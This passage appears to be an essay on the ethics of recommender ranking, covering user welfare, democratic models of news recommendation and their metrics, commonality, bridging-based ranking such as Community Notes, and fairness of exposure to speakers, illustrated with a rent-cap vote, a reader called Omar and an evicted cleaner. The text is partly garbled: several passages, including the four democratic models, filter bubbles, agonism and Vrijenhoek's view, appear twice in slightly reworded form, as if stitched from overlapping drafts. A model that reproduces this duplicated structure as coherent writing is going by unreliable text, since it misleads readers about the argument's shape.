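To protect the doctor, the company needs a principle about what people may do to one another, which no theory of Nadia's welfare supplies. Counting the doctor as a user too might not be enough. She may not have an account, and if the company simply adds up everyone's welfare, the pleasure of several thousand neighbours could outweigh her fear.

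Moehring and colleagues count the spread of private details among the harms that recommenders can worsen, and they want platforms outside the United States to measure harm to at-risk groups. Both proposals are sensible, but neither follows from the user's own long-term preferences.

Some harms have no particular victim. Lazar and colleagues point out that people may want a public sphere that supports democratic debate, but they can't express that wish by clicking on any single post. Each person who opens an insulting post makes public debate only slightly worse, and may reasonably think the fun is worth it. If millions of people make that choice, they can end up with a kind of debate most of them would have rejected in advance.

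Because citizens govern themselves, they have to follow politics, and a recommender should give them what they need to take part. Everyone should see the same topics, though not necessarily the same articles. One reader might get a short guide to a vote, while a lawyer gets a long one. The recommender should present the main views roughly in proportion to their support in society, in a tone that encourages people to join in.

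Deliberative theorists hold that people form their political views through discussion, by hearing and answering objections. The app therefore gives the competing arguments equal space and prefers a calm tone. It can still be personalised because, as Helberger points out, a recommender that knows what someone believes can find the article most likely to challenge them. If Omar favours the cap, the app shows him the economist first and shows his landlord the housing researcher first.

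In the critical model, that calm exchange seems less fair because people with little power often can't join it, or can't make themselves heard in the measured style it rewards. Under this model, the app should seek these people out and let them express anger, so it would put the cleaner at the top of the page.

The theories disagree about whether filter bubbles, in which personalised feeds isolate people among views like their own, are harmful. Deliberative theorists consider a bubble a clear failure. Helberger notes that in the liberal model it could be an "expertise bubble", where people who know a subject learn more about it. Helberger also notes that marginalised groups may need a space of their own before they can speak up outside it.

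*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that researchers have relied too heavily on a few theories, mainly liberal and deliberative ones, and were wrong to ignore agonism. Agonists regard political conflict as permanent and often healthy, provided opponents accept each other's right to take part. They might show readers an economist's view alongside a cleaner's, whether or not this ever led readers to agree.

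No recommender can satisfy all of these theories with three slots. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that no model is inherently better than the others and that each media company should choose one that fits its mission. This is reasonable for a newspaper, since readers can learn what it stands for and buy a different one. It is much less convincing for a platform that serves billions of people in countries with different political traditions, since most users did not choose the platform for its theory of democracy.

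The models still agree in some cases. A feed that never showed Omar any news of the vote would fail under the liberal model too. An outlet can also use different models in different places, for example by following the liberal model on most of the page and reserving one box for people whom the rest of the news leaves out.

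## Standards based on public discussion and democracy

If millions of reasonable choices can produce a public debate that nobody wanted, a company could judge its feed partly by the state of that debate. Lazar's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention V.2* outlines one such standard, a theory of communicative justice. Others come from theories of democracy, from public broadcasting and from attempts to reward posts that opposing groups both like.

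### Why free expression doesn't settle the ranking

Lazar accepts a strong right to free expression. He argues that people alone control what they think and say, so others, especially the state, should have very little power to interfere. But a company can fully respect that right and still not know how to rank content.

A platform that removes nothing could put either footballers' quarrels or reports of contaminated tap water at the top of everyone's feed. People are equally free to post under both rankings, so freedom of expression is no reason to prefer either. According to Lazar, this is because expression takes only a speaker, while communication also takes someone who pays attention, and a ranking distributes attention.

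He compares a platform to a tool that lets families with no common language talk to each other. The tool's inventor can see where it fails and update it. A rule against interfering with speech would do little to help the inventor decide what the tool should make easy to say.

Some theorists of free expression would reply that their principle already includes the interests of audiences and bystanders. Lazar considers this "false advertising", because such a theory is about communication and about values other than freedom. The dispute is mostly over labels, since theorists who keep the old name still have to say which interests count and how to share out attention.

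### What communication is for

Lazar treats the choice of what to amplify as a question of justice for two reasons. Attention is scarce, so more for one post means less for another. Communication also requires cooperation, whose benefits and burdens may be distributed unfairly.

Some of the interests Lazar lists are good in themselves, such as being acknowledged, having a real conversation and being treated as an equal. Communication is also a means to information, coordination, a sense of who one is, and entertainment. He also lists goods that people can only have together: a healthy information environment, a lively creative economy and what he calls civic robustness. A public sphere has civic robustness when publics can form in response to power, "both to counter it, and to provide it with positive direction".

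Suppose a company sends letters raising the rent of 1,000 tenants across a city, and each tenant assumes nobody else got one. One tenant posts about it. Few users rent from that company, so the post gets 40 likes and drops down the feed. A feed designed for civic robustness would try to show the post to the other tenants.

On Lazar's account, the tenants need accurate information about the company and private channels for planning if they are to act together. They also need to attend to the same thing, know that the others are doing so, and trust one another enough to stick to a plan when half of them want to negotiate and half want to withhold rent. A ranking can help a good deal with information and shared attention, but probably less with trust.

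Lazar distinguishes civic robustness from democracy because people also need some way to hold to account those they don't elect, such as their landlord or university. He also rejects Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung's stricter ideal that people should justify their demands by appeal to the common good, because educated and confident people find that easier, whether or not their case is better. A tenant who writes "I can't pay this" tells the others what they need to know without making such an appeal.

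### Treating people as equals

A company that simply maximised these interests might serve most people very well by serving a few very badly. Lazar's norms limit how the company may pursue those interests.

Because people disagree about what matters, Lazar wants platforms to concentrate on what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, which are useful to people whatever else they want. Reliable news about rents, for example, is useful to both tenants and landlords. Under this norm, a company may not promote its owner's politics. Lazar admits that people will still disagree about whether a particular post is manipulative.

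Platforms must also share benefits and burdens fairly. Speakers should have a fair opportunity to reach people. For audiences, Lazar gives extra weight to groups that are already worse served because of their position in society, so a platform with excellent health information in English and rumours in Somali would have a reason to fix the Somali feed first. Telling people to block their abusers distributes burdens unfairly, because it makes the targets of abuse do the policing.

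Another norm requires rules to be enforced proportionately, which is difficult when harm comes from many small acts. Suppose 1,000 people each post a snide hint about a nurse, and each post has a one-in-1,000 chance of provoking someone to attack her. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one attack is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Lazar calls this a stochastic harm. In a collective harm, each post does a little damage but the total is serious, as when 1,000 people mock the same teenager. Banning any one poster would be excessive. Demoting the posts is a better response, since the platform joined them together.

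Lazar's remaining norms concern who decides and how. Platforms should publish their rules, apply them consistently and let outsiders examine the effects of the whole system. He doubts that letting users choose a ranking algorithm would solve the problem, because many of the goods at stake are collective. For example, the tenants could each choose a feed they liked and still never find one another.

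A sceptic might agree with all of this and still ask what gives a company the legitimate authority to promote civic ends. Lazar replies that platforms can't avoid shaping public discussion, so they should do it well until democratic institutions give them a mandate. But as with the charge of paternalism, having to choose some ranking doesn't entitle a company to choose one that makes people better citizens.

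The theory also doesn't specify how to weigh the tenants' post against a comedy sketch that 100,000 people would enjoy, and Lazar presents it as a first attempt. Theories of democracy give more specific guidance, at least for news.

### Four front pages from the same ten stories

*On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) starts from the idea that news media in a democracy inform citizens and provide a forum in which opposing ideas meet. Theories of democracy differ over how important each function is. Helberger works out what liberal, participatory and deliberative theories imply for news recommenders, and touches on critical theories. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) covers all four.

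Omar, a hypothetical reader, mostly reads about football and cycling. His city votes next month on a rent cap. A news app must choose three of ten stories for the top of his page. The numbers show one plausible top three under each model.

| Story | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's football club may sell its striker | 1 | – | – | – |
| Inside the club's accounts | 2 | – | – | – |
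| Five new racing bikes tested | 3 | – | – | – |
| A plain guide to the rent-cap vote | – | 1 | – | – |
| Where each party stands on the cap | – | 2 | 3 | – |
| How to speak at Thursday's public meeting | – | 3 | – | 3 |
| An economist's case against the cap | – | – | 1 | – |
| A housing researcher's case for the cap | – | – | 2 | – |
| An evicted cleaner's furious account of her landlord | – | – | – | 1 |
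| Wheelchair users shut out of the city's flats | – | – | – | 2 |

In the liberal model, citizens are the best judges of what they need to know, and their main political task is to vote. Omar may read about football all year if that is his own choice. He still needs enough information to vote, so the site might move the guide up in the final week or keep it in a fixed box outside the recommendations. Helberger worries that a liberal recommender might misread what people want, manipulate them, or concentrate power over opinion in the hands of whoever holds the data.

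Participatory theorists expect more of Omar. Citizens govern themselves, so they shouldn't ignore politics, and the app should give them what they need to take part. Everyone sees the same topics, but the articles can differ, so Omar might get a short guide to the vote while a lawyer gets a long one. The app presents the main views roughly in proportion to their support in society, in a tone that encourages people to join in.

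Deliberative theorists hold that people form their political views through discussion, by hearing and answering objections. The app therefore gives the competing arguments equal space and prefers a calm tone. It can still treat readers differently because, as Helberger points out, a recommender that has data on someone's beliefs can find the article most likely to challenge those beliefs. If Omar favours the cap, the app shows him the economist first and shows his landlord the housing researcher first.

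Critical theorists argue that calm debate is less fair than it looks, because people with little power often can't join it or can't make themselves heard in the measured style it rewards. On this view, a recommender system should seek out these people's posts and amplify them even when they are angry, for example by putting a cleaner's post at the top of the feed.

The theorists disagree about filter bubbles, which personalised feeds are said to create by isolating people among views like their own. Deliberative theorists see a bubble as a clear failure. Helberger notes that liberals could welcome some as "expertise bubbles", where people who know a subject learn more about it. She also notes that marginalised groups may need a space of their own before they can speak up outside it.

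*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) argues that researchers have drawn on too narrow a range of theories, mainly liberal and deliberative ones, and should also have considered agonism. Agonists regard political conflict as permanent and often healthy, provided opponents accept each other's right to take part. They might show readers an economist's view beside a cleaner's without expecting them to reach agreement.

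A recommender with three slots cannot satisfy all of these theories. Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that no model is inherently better than another and that each media company should choose one that fits its mission. This is reasonable for a newspaper, since readers can learn what it stands for and buy a different one. It is much less convincing for a platform whose billions of users live in countries with different political traditions and mostly did not choose it for its theory of democracy.

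The models still agree in some cases. A feed that never showed Omar any mention of the vote would fail under the liberal model too. An outlet can also use different models in different places, for example by following the liberal model on most of the page and reserving one box for people whom the rest of the news leaves out.

### Measuring the difference

Editors can judge whether one front page fits their model of democracy, but they can't check a million personalised ones. Vrijenhoek and colleagues therefore derive five metrics from these models, including calibration, which applies separately to topics and to complexity.

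| Metric | What it measures | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | How well topics match the reader's history | Close | Loose | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | How well difficulty suits the reader | Close | Close | – | – |
| Fragmentation | How little different readers' news events overlap | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Activation | How emotional the stories are | – | Medium | Low | High |
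| Representation | Each viewpoint's share of the page | – | As in society | Equal | Inverted |
| Alternative voices | How often minorities appear, relative to the majority | – | Medium | – | High |

(The paper's text asks for low fragmentation under the critical model, though its own summary table leaves that cell empty.)

A page with a football report, a recipe and a weather forecast would score well on the diversity metrics that engineers normally use, even though it contains no political disagreement. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) calls this kind of diversity descriptive. The metrics in the table are normative because each measures variety that serves some democratic aim.

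The metric for alternative voices is the simplest to calculate:

(minority mentions on the page ÷ minority mentions in all articles) ÷ (majority mentions on the page ÷ majority mentions in all articles)

If the available articles mention 20 people from minorities and 180 from the majority, and the page mentions 4 and 16, the score is (4/20) ÷ (16/180) = 2.25. A score above 1 means the page gives minorities more prominence than the articles as a whole do. (One sentence in the paper reverses this.) Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that a mention could be hostile.

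The 2020 metrics used different scales, and most ignored the order of the stories. In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) rebuilt all five as a single calculation. It compares two distributions, such as the viewpoints on a reader's page and those in all the available articles, and gives a divergence from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A story at rank r has a weight of 1/r, so stories lower on the page count for less.

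The order of stories can greatly affect a page's balance. Suppose a page has two stories for the rent cap, followed by two against it. The weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the stories for the cap have 1.5 of the total weight of 2.08, or 72%. The page's divergence from the equal split that the deliberative model requires is 0 if order is ignored and 0.19 if it counts. If attention does fall off in this way, one story for the cap above three against would come much closer to an equal split, at 48% to 52%.

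The researchers tried *RADio* on six recommenders, using records of what MSN News showed a million people in late 2019. Four were neural networks trained to predict clicks, one picked the most popular stories, and one picked at random. The neural networks scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on fragmentation, while the random picks scored 0.94, and the paper suggests that the networks would therefore better suit a broadcaster with participatory aims. But a score of 0.88 still means almost no overlap between different readers' recommendations, so even the best network was far from giving readers a common agenda.

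The new calculation also introduced a fault that the 2020 versions of the alternative voices and activation metrics didn't have. A divergence measures how much two distributions differ, but not in which direction, so a page that dropped every minority voice could score high on alternative voices, and a page much calmer than the available news could score high on activation. Random picks got the highest score for alternative voices in the test, but the paper sensibly does not conclude that critical theorists should choose their news at random.

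The data behind the scores were also rough. The software counted people as minority voices if it detected their names but couldn't link them to a Wikipedia page. This test would include an obscure millionaire but exclude a famous disabled activist. The researchers call their methods an imperfect approximation. An editor would need much better labels before acting on the scores.

*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that a *RADio* score is not good or bad in itself, and *D-RDW* (2025) compares recommenders with stated target values. Even a recommender that matches its target perfectly is limited by the articles available. If a newspaper never interviews tenants, its recommender can reproduce the paper's balance of views exactly and still leave out tenants' views.

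### Public service media and shared culture

These metrics make little sense for music and film. An editor can pair an article supporting the rent cap with one opposing it, but songs can't be paired this way, and people don't want a love story to have low activation. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira et al., 2023) instead takes its standard from public service media, organisations such as the BBC that answer to the public, often receive public money and are meant to be independent of government. The team included the computer scientist Fernando Diaz and the media scholar Georgina Born.

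They draw on two principles in particular. Universality means giving a whole population some cultural experiences in common. Diversity means including works from many genres and groups, especially groups that the industry tends to neglect. The researchers argue that together these principles strengthen cultural citizenship, meaning people's standing as members of a shared culture in which their own group is visible and treated with dignity.

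They argue that culture is a democratic matter because citizens need sympathy as well as information. They cite the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that compassion depends on works that engage people's emotions, and the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who wrote that the quality of life for minorities depends on the whole society knowing more about their experience. On this view, a film about growing up in Dakar serves democracy by making viewers care about someone, a standard that would not suit a report on a rent cap.

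Personalisation can provide diversity without universality. A streaming service might own hundreds of African films and recommend them only to people who already watch such films. Its catalogue would be diverse and its recommendations accurate, but most subscribers would never come across an African film.

The researchers' metric, commonality, is meant to detect this. Human editors first choose categories to promote, such as films by women or music from outside the West. The researchers want editors to choose because genres and identities change and people argue over them, and because editors can consult a "value community", the paper's term for the people who know and care about a kind of work.

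The next step estimates how familiar each user becomes with a category. The metric assumes that people read down a list and go on to the next item with a fixed probability γ. For a long list, the formula comes to

familiarity = (sum of γ^(rank − 1) for each work in the category that appears in the list) ÷ (number of works in the category)

Suppose the category contains four Senegalese films, γ is 0.5, and a user's list has two of the films, at ranks 1 and 3. Familiarity is then (1 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.31. If the two films were at ranks 5 and 6, it would be 0.02.

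Commonality is the product of all the users' scores. Here are two invented recommenders with three users each:

| Recommender | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average familiarity | Commonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.016 |

A does better on average, but B has twice the commonality because it leaves nobody out. A single user with a score of zero would reduce the product to zero. This strictness is deliberate, but it seems excessive for a service with millions of subscribers, some of whom only want cartoons for their children.

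Ferraro and colleagues tested the metric on films, music and books and found that it measured something that existing metrics of accuracy, diversity and fairness did not. They suggest that improving commonality may require recommendations that are not personalised. Their experiments don't show that people who see the same Senegalese film become more tolerant, and "familiarity" is too strong a word for having a title appear in one's list.

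People who watch the same film may not know that others have seen it too. A radio audience in 1960 knew that half the country was listening, but ten million people could watch a film listed under "Picked for you" without realising that they had something to talk about. A label such as "This week's film for everyone" would do more for universality than a better score. It would suit a public broadcaster better than a private company, because the broadcaster has a public mandate to choose such a film, while the company would have to justify its claim to one.

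### Rewarding agreement across a divide

Bridging-based ranking favours items approved of by people who usually disagree. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and governance, made the case for it in a 2022 report. Under engagement ranking, likes from one side and angry replies from the other may both raise a divisive post's score. Politicians and publishers adapt to what gets seen, so if visibility depended on approval from both sides, they would have a reason to avoid insults and look for wording that opponents could accept.

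The aim is to reduce affective polarization, people's dislike of the opposing political group, without requiring them to agree on policy. Experiments are needed to determine whether this works.

A small example shows how the ranking can change. Group 1 has 1,000 people and group 2 has 200.

| Post | Approval in group 1 | Approval in group 2 | Total approvals | Lower group rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
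| X | 900 (90%) | 20 (10%) | 920 | 10% |
| Y | 600 (60%) | 120 (60%) | 720 | 60% |

X wins on total approval, mainly because group 1 is five times as large as group 2. Y wins if we compare each item's lower group approval rate, which is 60% for Y and 10% for X. Y also wins if we multiply the two groups' rates, as commonality multiplies users' scores, with 0.36 against 0.09 for X.

The best-known bridging system doesn't rank posts. Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in 2021, lets users write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the system shows a note publicly only if it appeals to raters with different outlooks. Nobody tells the system which side a rater is on. The basic model infers this from the ratings:

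predicted rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's broad appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is a constant for all ratings. The two viewpoints are positions on a scale that the model learns from who agrees with whom. The product of the viewpoints is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative if they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. Training fits all these values together to match the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. In the published version, the penalty on broad appeal is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the model attributes praise to a shared viewpoint where it can. A note normally needs a broad appeal of about 0.40 to appear.

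Suppose X and Y were notes whose average ratings were the approval rates above. Suppose also that group 1 is at −1 on the scale, group 2 is at +1, and μ and generosity add up to 0.15. Ignoring the penalties, X's ratings fit a broad appeal of 0.35 and a viewpoint of −0.4, because 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.4 = 0.9 for group 1 and 0.15 + 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.1 for group 2. Y's ratings fit a broad appeal of 0.45 and a viewpoint of 0. Only Y would pass the threshold, and adding another 1,000 people to group 1 who share its opinions wouldn't help X.

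In the simplified model, broad appeal depends on the midpoint between the two groups, which is not quite the same as taking the lower rate. A note with ratings of 100% and 30% would beat Y, because great enthusiasm on one side can make up for some dislike on the other.

Ranking by bridging alone might fill a feed with bland posts, such as photographs of puppies, because nearly everyone approves of them. Community Notes mostly avoids this problem because raters judge whether a note is helpful about a particular post, so a likeable but irrelevant note fails. A feed could similarly compare posts only with others on the same subject. Bridging would then help choose among posts about the rent cap, while another part of the standard would determine how much people should hear about rents.

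It is harder to keep bridging from suppressing justified anger. In 1961, activists known as the Freedom Riders rode buses through the American South to challenge segregation. Gallup found that 22% of Americans approved of what they were doing and 61% disapproved. Approval was presumably far lower among white Southerners, so a ranking that required their approval would have given the Riders' case little exposure. A defender of bridging could answer that it would have favoured the version of the case most likely to persuade opponents. That might have helped the Riders, but it would have let segregationists limit how much attention the protest got.

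Critical theorists and agonists have good reason to object to a feed that ranks political posts only by bridging. Deliberative theorists should be wary of it too, since a good argument often annoys the people it is aimed at. The objection is weaker if bridging is only one term in the ranking score, or if it is used to rank notes about facts but not protest.

Bridging also protects only the groups it takes into account. Tenants and landlords might both enjoy a post that mocks Roma families, and the post would then score very well when ranked by the lower of their two approval rates. Adding Roma users as a third group would fix this case, but someone has to decide which groups to add. A model that learns one scale from everybody's ratings will tend to find the largest divide, and a group that makes up 1% of raters may hardly affect that scale.

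This makes bridging less neutral than it appears. A company that uses it can avoid saying whether the rent cap is a good idea, but it still decides that approval across one divide deserves more attention than approval across another. Most landlords would mark down the evicted cleaner's story, and she could fairly object to their dislike determining how many people hear it.

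## Standards based on fairness to speakers

The cleaner might object even if readers lose nothing by missing her story and the debate over the rent cap goes perfectly well without it. Her complaint would be that the ranking is unfair to her. Standards based on users' welfare or on democracy mostly have no place for this complaint, because they value a speaker's reach for what it does for other people. (Lazar's communicative justice is a partial exception, since it gives speakers a fair opportunity to reach people.)

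Speakers have a stake in what gets recommended because, as Milano, Taddeo and Floridi point out in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, a recommendation can bring their work more or less attention. But having a stake does not by itself give them a moral claim. A café owner, for example, is not wronged when a better café opens across the road and she loses customers to it.

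### Speech and reach

Brown (2024), in *Algorithmic Amplification and the Right to Reach*, argues that social media users have a moral right to an equal opportunity to reach others in the digital public sphere. He bases this right on the same interests that support a right to free speech. People speak partly to test their ideas, win recognition and influence public decisions, and they can do none of this on a platform whose ranking hides their posts.

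This right differs from two others that people often confuse with it. One is the right not to be censored, which the cleaner could invoke if the platform deleted her post. *Private Censorship and Structural Dominance* argues that platforms open to the public should have to uphold their users' free speech under certain conditions, such as when they dominate the market or make arbitrary decisions. A platform could meet that obligation without showing her post to anyone.

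The right Brown describes also does not guarantee the speaker an audience. If the platform shows her post to 500 people and they all scroll past, she has had her opportunity. She has a complaint under Brown's principle if the post stays up but the ranking hardly ever shows it to anyone, while showing a landlord's post to thousands.

Brown considers three remedies, which he calls floors, ceilings and affirmative amplification. A floor would presumably guarantee each speaker a minimum reach, a ceiling would limit how far one speaker's posts could spread, and affirmative amplification would give extra reach to speakers who have had unfairly little.

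The interests behind free speech seem to support a floor more clearly than they support equality. *Amplified Speech*, an article on US constitutional law, argues that speakers gain less from each additional listener as their audience grows. A hundred strangers on the streets of New York would give most people plenty of disagreement to learn from, and half a million would not be 5,000 times as useful. Self-respect depends mainly on recognition from a fairly small circle of supporters. If 2,000 people read the cleaner's post and some of them answer, it hardly matters to the cleaner's learning or self-respect that a footballer reaches 20 million.

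People compete for political influence, so a writer with 2,000 readers has less of it if a landlords' association reaches every voter in the city. *Amplified Speech* accepts that citizens need some real chance to influence public opinion, but denies that this could justify unlimited reach, since "we cannot all be heard by millions". Brown's case for equality is therefore strongest for political speech. It is harder to see why people who post holiday photos all need equal reach.

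### Attention that people are due

Miranda Fricker argued that we can wrong people as knowers by giving their words less credibility than they deserve, for example out of prejudice. In *Epistemic Injustice and the Attention Economy*, Smith and Archer (2020) argue that we can also wrong people by giving them less attention than they are due, which they call an epistemic attention deficit.

In *It is not enough to listen carefully*, Smith and Archer illustrate this with a pupil called Shawn, who raises his hand and quietly says his teacher's name. The teacher is answering a group of middle-class students and doesn't notice, so Shawn sighs and puts his hand down. The teacher never heard Shawn, so he can't have disbelieved him.

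Someone who gets too little attention has less influence over what other people believe, which subjects they consider important and what they take for granted in discussion. Smith and Archer hold that contributing to shared knowledge is part of being a knower, so getting too little attention is a harm in itself. It also shuts people out of asking questions and trying out ideas, and it can push them to imitate the sort of people who get heard.

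Smith and Archer offer no general theory of how much attention people are due, but they say that it depends on the context and that a deficit can be absolute or relative. People living in poverty have relevant experience, so they are due some attention in news reports on poverty. Smith and Archer cite a study which found that only 13% of British news reports on poverty featured anyone experiencing it. A report that quoted a few poor people could meet the absolute minimum but still leave them with a relative deficit, if it gave far too much of its space to wealthy people's opinions on what poverty is like.

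On this account, the cleaner is due attention on evictions because she knows about them, but she has no similar claim to attention on vaccines. This standard is more selective than Brown's but harder to apply, because it defines a deficit as unjust without identifying who has one.

The theory does explain why views alone are a poor measure. Smith and Archer describe a disruptive pupil who gets much of the teacher's time, though the teacher never takes his ideas seriously. Similarly, if a million people watched the cleaner's video to laugh at her accent, she might still have an attention deficit.

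### Dividing 1,000 views

Researchers who study fairness in recommender systems usually measure exposure, meaning how often the system shows a creator's items. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) lists exposure, royalties and places on playlists among the things a musician might care about.

Equal exposure gives every creator the same number of views. Exposure in proportion to merit follows a formula:

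creator's views = total views × creator's merit ÷ sum of all creators' merit

Exposure by group sets a share for each group of creators, such as half the views for newcomers.

In an invented example, four people post about the rent cap, and the feed has 1,000 views to divide among them. A comedian and a landlords' spokesman are well established, while a housing researcher and the cleaner are new. Of every 100 people who see each post, 40 like the comedian's, 30 the spokesman's, 20 the researcher's and 10 the cleaner's. A panel scores the posts 1, 3, 4 and 2, in the same order, for how informative they are. In the group column, the established pair and the new pair each get 500 views, which are divided within each pair by likes.

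| Creator | Actual views | Equal | Merit as likes | Merit as information | Equal by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedian | 700 | 250 | 400 | 100 | 286 |
| Landlords' spokesman | 200 | 250 | 300 | 300 | 214 |
| Housing researcher | 80 | 250 | 200 | 400 | 333 |
| Cleaner | 20 | 250 | 100 | 200 | 167 |
| Views that would have to move | – | 450 | 300 | 600 | 414 |

The bottom row gives a simple measure of unfairness, the number of views a company would have to move from creators with too many to creators with too few. The company can come close to any of these divisions by varying the order of posts from user to user.

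The two merit columns use the same formula, but different people come first in each. If merit means likes, creators deserve reach only to the extent that readers enjoy their posts, so the standard is based on users' preferences. If merit means informing people, the standard comes from a view about public discussion. The formula doesn't determine which definition to use, so anyone who wants to reward merit still has to decide what is worth promoting.

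Once that decision is made, fairness requires that creators of equal merit get equal exposure, and it rules out giving nearly all exposure to whoever is slightly ahead. The comedian's post was twice as popular per viewer as the researcher's, but it got almost nine times the views.

Estimates of merit can also be unfair. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, systems learn stereotypes when they estimate people's preferences, and ranking can amplify the resulting bias. The summary describes a method that treats exposure as a scarce good to divide among creators, while also counting users' interest in a good ranking. It makes any change that benefits some people and harms nobody. When helping some people would harm others, it gives priority to whoever is worst off.

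The company can build in that priority by maximizing the sum of the square roots of creators' views, so that each extra view a creator gets counts for less than the one before. Moving 100 views from the comedian to the cleaner raises their combined total from 30.9 (√700 + √20) to 35.4 (√600 + √120). Applied to creators alone, the rule would lead to equal shares. Users' interests favor unequal shares, and the company has to decide how much weight to give those interests.

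Group measures depend heavily on the choice of groups. Suppose the comedian and the cleaner rent their homes and the other two own theirs. Tenants already have 720 of the 1,000 views, so equal exposure for tenants and owners would require moving 220 views to the owners. The cleaner has only 20 views and might end up with fewer.

Outsiders often can't calculate such figures. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Brown, 2025), an article on the Blog of the APA, discusses penalties that limit a post's spread without its author's knowledge. Journalists at The Markup found that Instagram had heavily demoted non-graphic images of war, but they found no evidence that it suppressed pro-Palestinian users' images more often than pro-Israeli users'. Brown points out that Meta's staff are better placed to find such evidence or rule it out. He argues that hidden penalties wrong citizens in general,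 because people have a duty to help make institutions fair and can't correct an unfairness they can't see.

Brown does not count a post's low reach as a penalty when it results from a prediction of low engagement. His right to reach seems to cover that case as well, since a speaker may lose as much opportunity from a low prediction as from a penalty. A company could publish every penalty without increasing the cleaner's 20 views.

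### Does anyone have to listen?

Many people will reply that nobody owes the cleaner their attention. *Are Algorithms Incompatible With Free Speech?*, in the newsletter Arc Digital, argues that a platform that doesn't boost speakers interferes with them only if it owed them a boost. That is correct, but it leaves open whether the platform does owe them one, as Brown tries to show.

Even philosophers who believe in a duty to listen don't give a speaker a claim on any particular listener. Joshi and McKenna, in *The Duty to Listen*, argue that everyone relies on a common stock of knowledge, and that people should help maintain it by listening critically. They base this duty on the value of the stock and not on respect owed to speakers. It is also an imperfect duty, like the duty to help people in need, so each of us has some freedom over when and how to fulfil it.

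Brown's claim survives this objection because it is against the platform, and users would remain free to scroll past the cleaner's post or block her. Similarly, an employer doesn't owe any applicant the job, but an applicant can still complain if the employer throws away her letter unread.

A floor would still take up space in users' feeds. On a platform where a million people each write one post and see 100 posts a day, the average post gets 100 views. Guaranteeing every post 20 views would take up at most a fifth of what people see, and less in practice because many posts would reach 20 anyway. A fifth seems a lot to ask of Nadia on her bus ride home. A floor of two views would take up at most 2% of her feed, but it would do very little for speakers. A company could reasonably set a higher floor for posts about an upcoming vote than for posts about lunch.

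Some posts have no claim to a minimum level of exposure. Howard (2024), in *The Ethics of Social Media*, argues that platforms have an especially strict duty not to amplify wrongful speech, because amplifying it makes them complicit in the harm. Someone who publishes a doctor's home address, for example, can't demand an equal share of views. Howard extends the duty to innocuous posts that become harmful only when amplified, which could limit the reach of people who have done nothing wrong.

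### Prolific and automated accounts

Giving every post an equal chance of being shown would reward whoever posts most, as a newest-first feed does. If a cleaner posts once and a promoter posts 99 times, the cleaner gets 1% of their combined views. Giving every account an equal chance would raise her share to half, but the promoter could cut it back to 1% by opening another 98 accounts.

The obvious reply is that the right belongs to people, so extra or automated accounts add no further claim. This is hard to put into practice because, as Milano and colleagues note, one person may have several accounts and a whole family may share one. Checking everyone's identity would help, but it could frighten off a tenant who posts anonymously because she fears her landlord. A platform could instead let new accounts earn their floor gradually and limit the total reach of accounts that appear to act together.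 The platform would sometimes make mistakes, so people would need a way to appeal.

Rewarding merit doesn't remove the problem, because promoters can buy likes too. Burke and colleagues observe that creators sometimes have a reason to misrepresent their items so that the algorithm promotes them, and that platforms may therefore keep creators from learning how it works. How to share results with creators without helping them cheat is still an open question.

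This conflicts with Brown's wish to let users see the penalties on their posts and accounts. He allows exceptions. For example, a 40-year-old who keeps trying to befriend 14-year-olds shouldn't learn that the platform has restricted him. Spammers would be another sensible exception, though a platform could abuse it by calling its critics spammers.

### Early luck

An equal start may still produce very unequal results. *Amplified Speech* describes how a small crowd around a speaker attracts a larger one, and calls such cascades unpredictable. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let thousands of people download songs by unknown bands. Some participants could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Success was more unequal among songs for these participants, and the same song could do well in one group and poorly in another.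 The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but luck made a large difference to the rest.

Luck alone can give equally good creators very different audiences. In a simple model, two such creators start with one view each, and each new view goes to one of them with a probability equal to that creator's share of the views so far. In the long run, there is a 50% chance that one of them will have more than three times the other's audience. If the company gives each of them ten views before allocating views by popularity, that chance falls to about 2%.

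Real audiences are more complicated than the model, but it suggests that even a small floor can help a lot if it comes early. Users may benefit too. Milano and colleagues point out that showing each person the safest choice may serve that person best, while trying less familiar items may be better for users as a whole, because the system learns from the results.

Some luck would remain, and a fair procedure doesn't have to remove all of it. But a company that rewards merit should count likes per view instead of total likes, and hide the running count while a post is new, so that it doesn't mistake luck for merit.

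## Turning a standard into a ranking score

A ranking formula works only with numbers, so a company that has chosen a standard has to express it as a number. This is fairly easy for some standards. Fairness to speakers needs a count of how many views each creator gets, and bridging and commonality need data on how different people rate the same items or whether they see them. A standard about what posts say, such as "promote posts that treat opponents with respect", is harder to apply because clicks don't show whether a post is respectful. The company needs a value label for every post, which is a score for how strongly the post expresses a given value.

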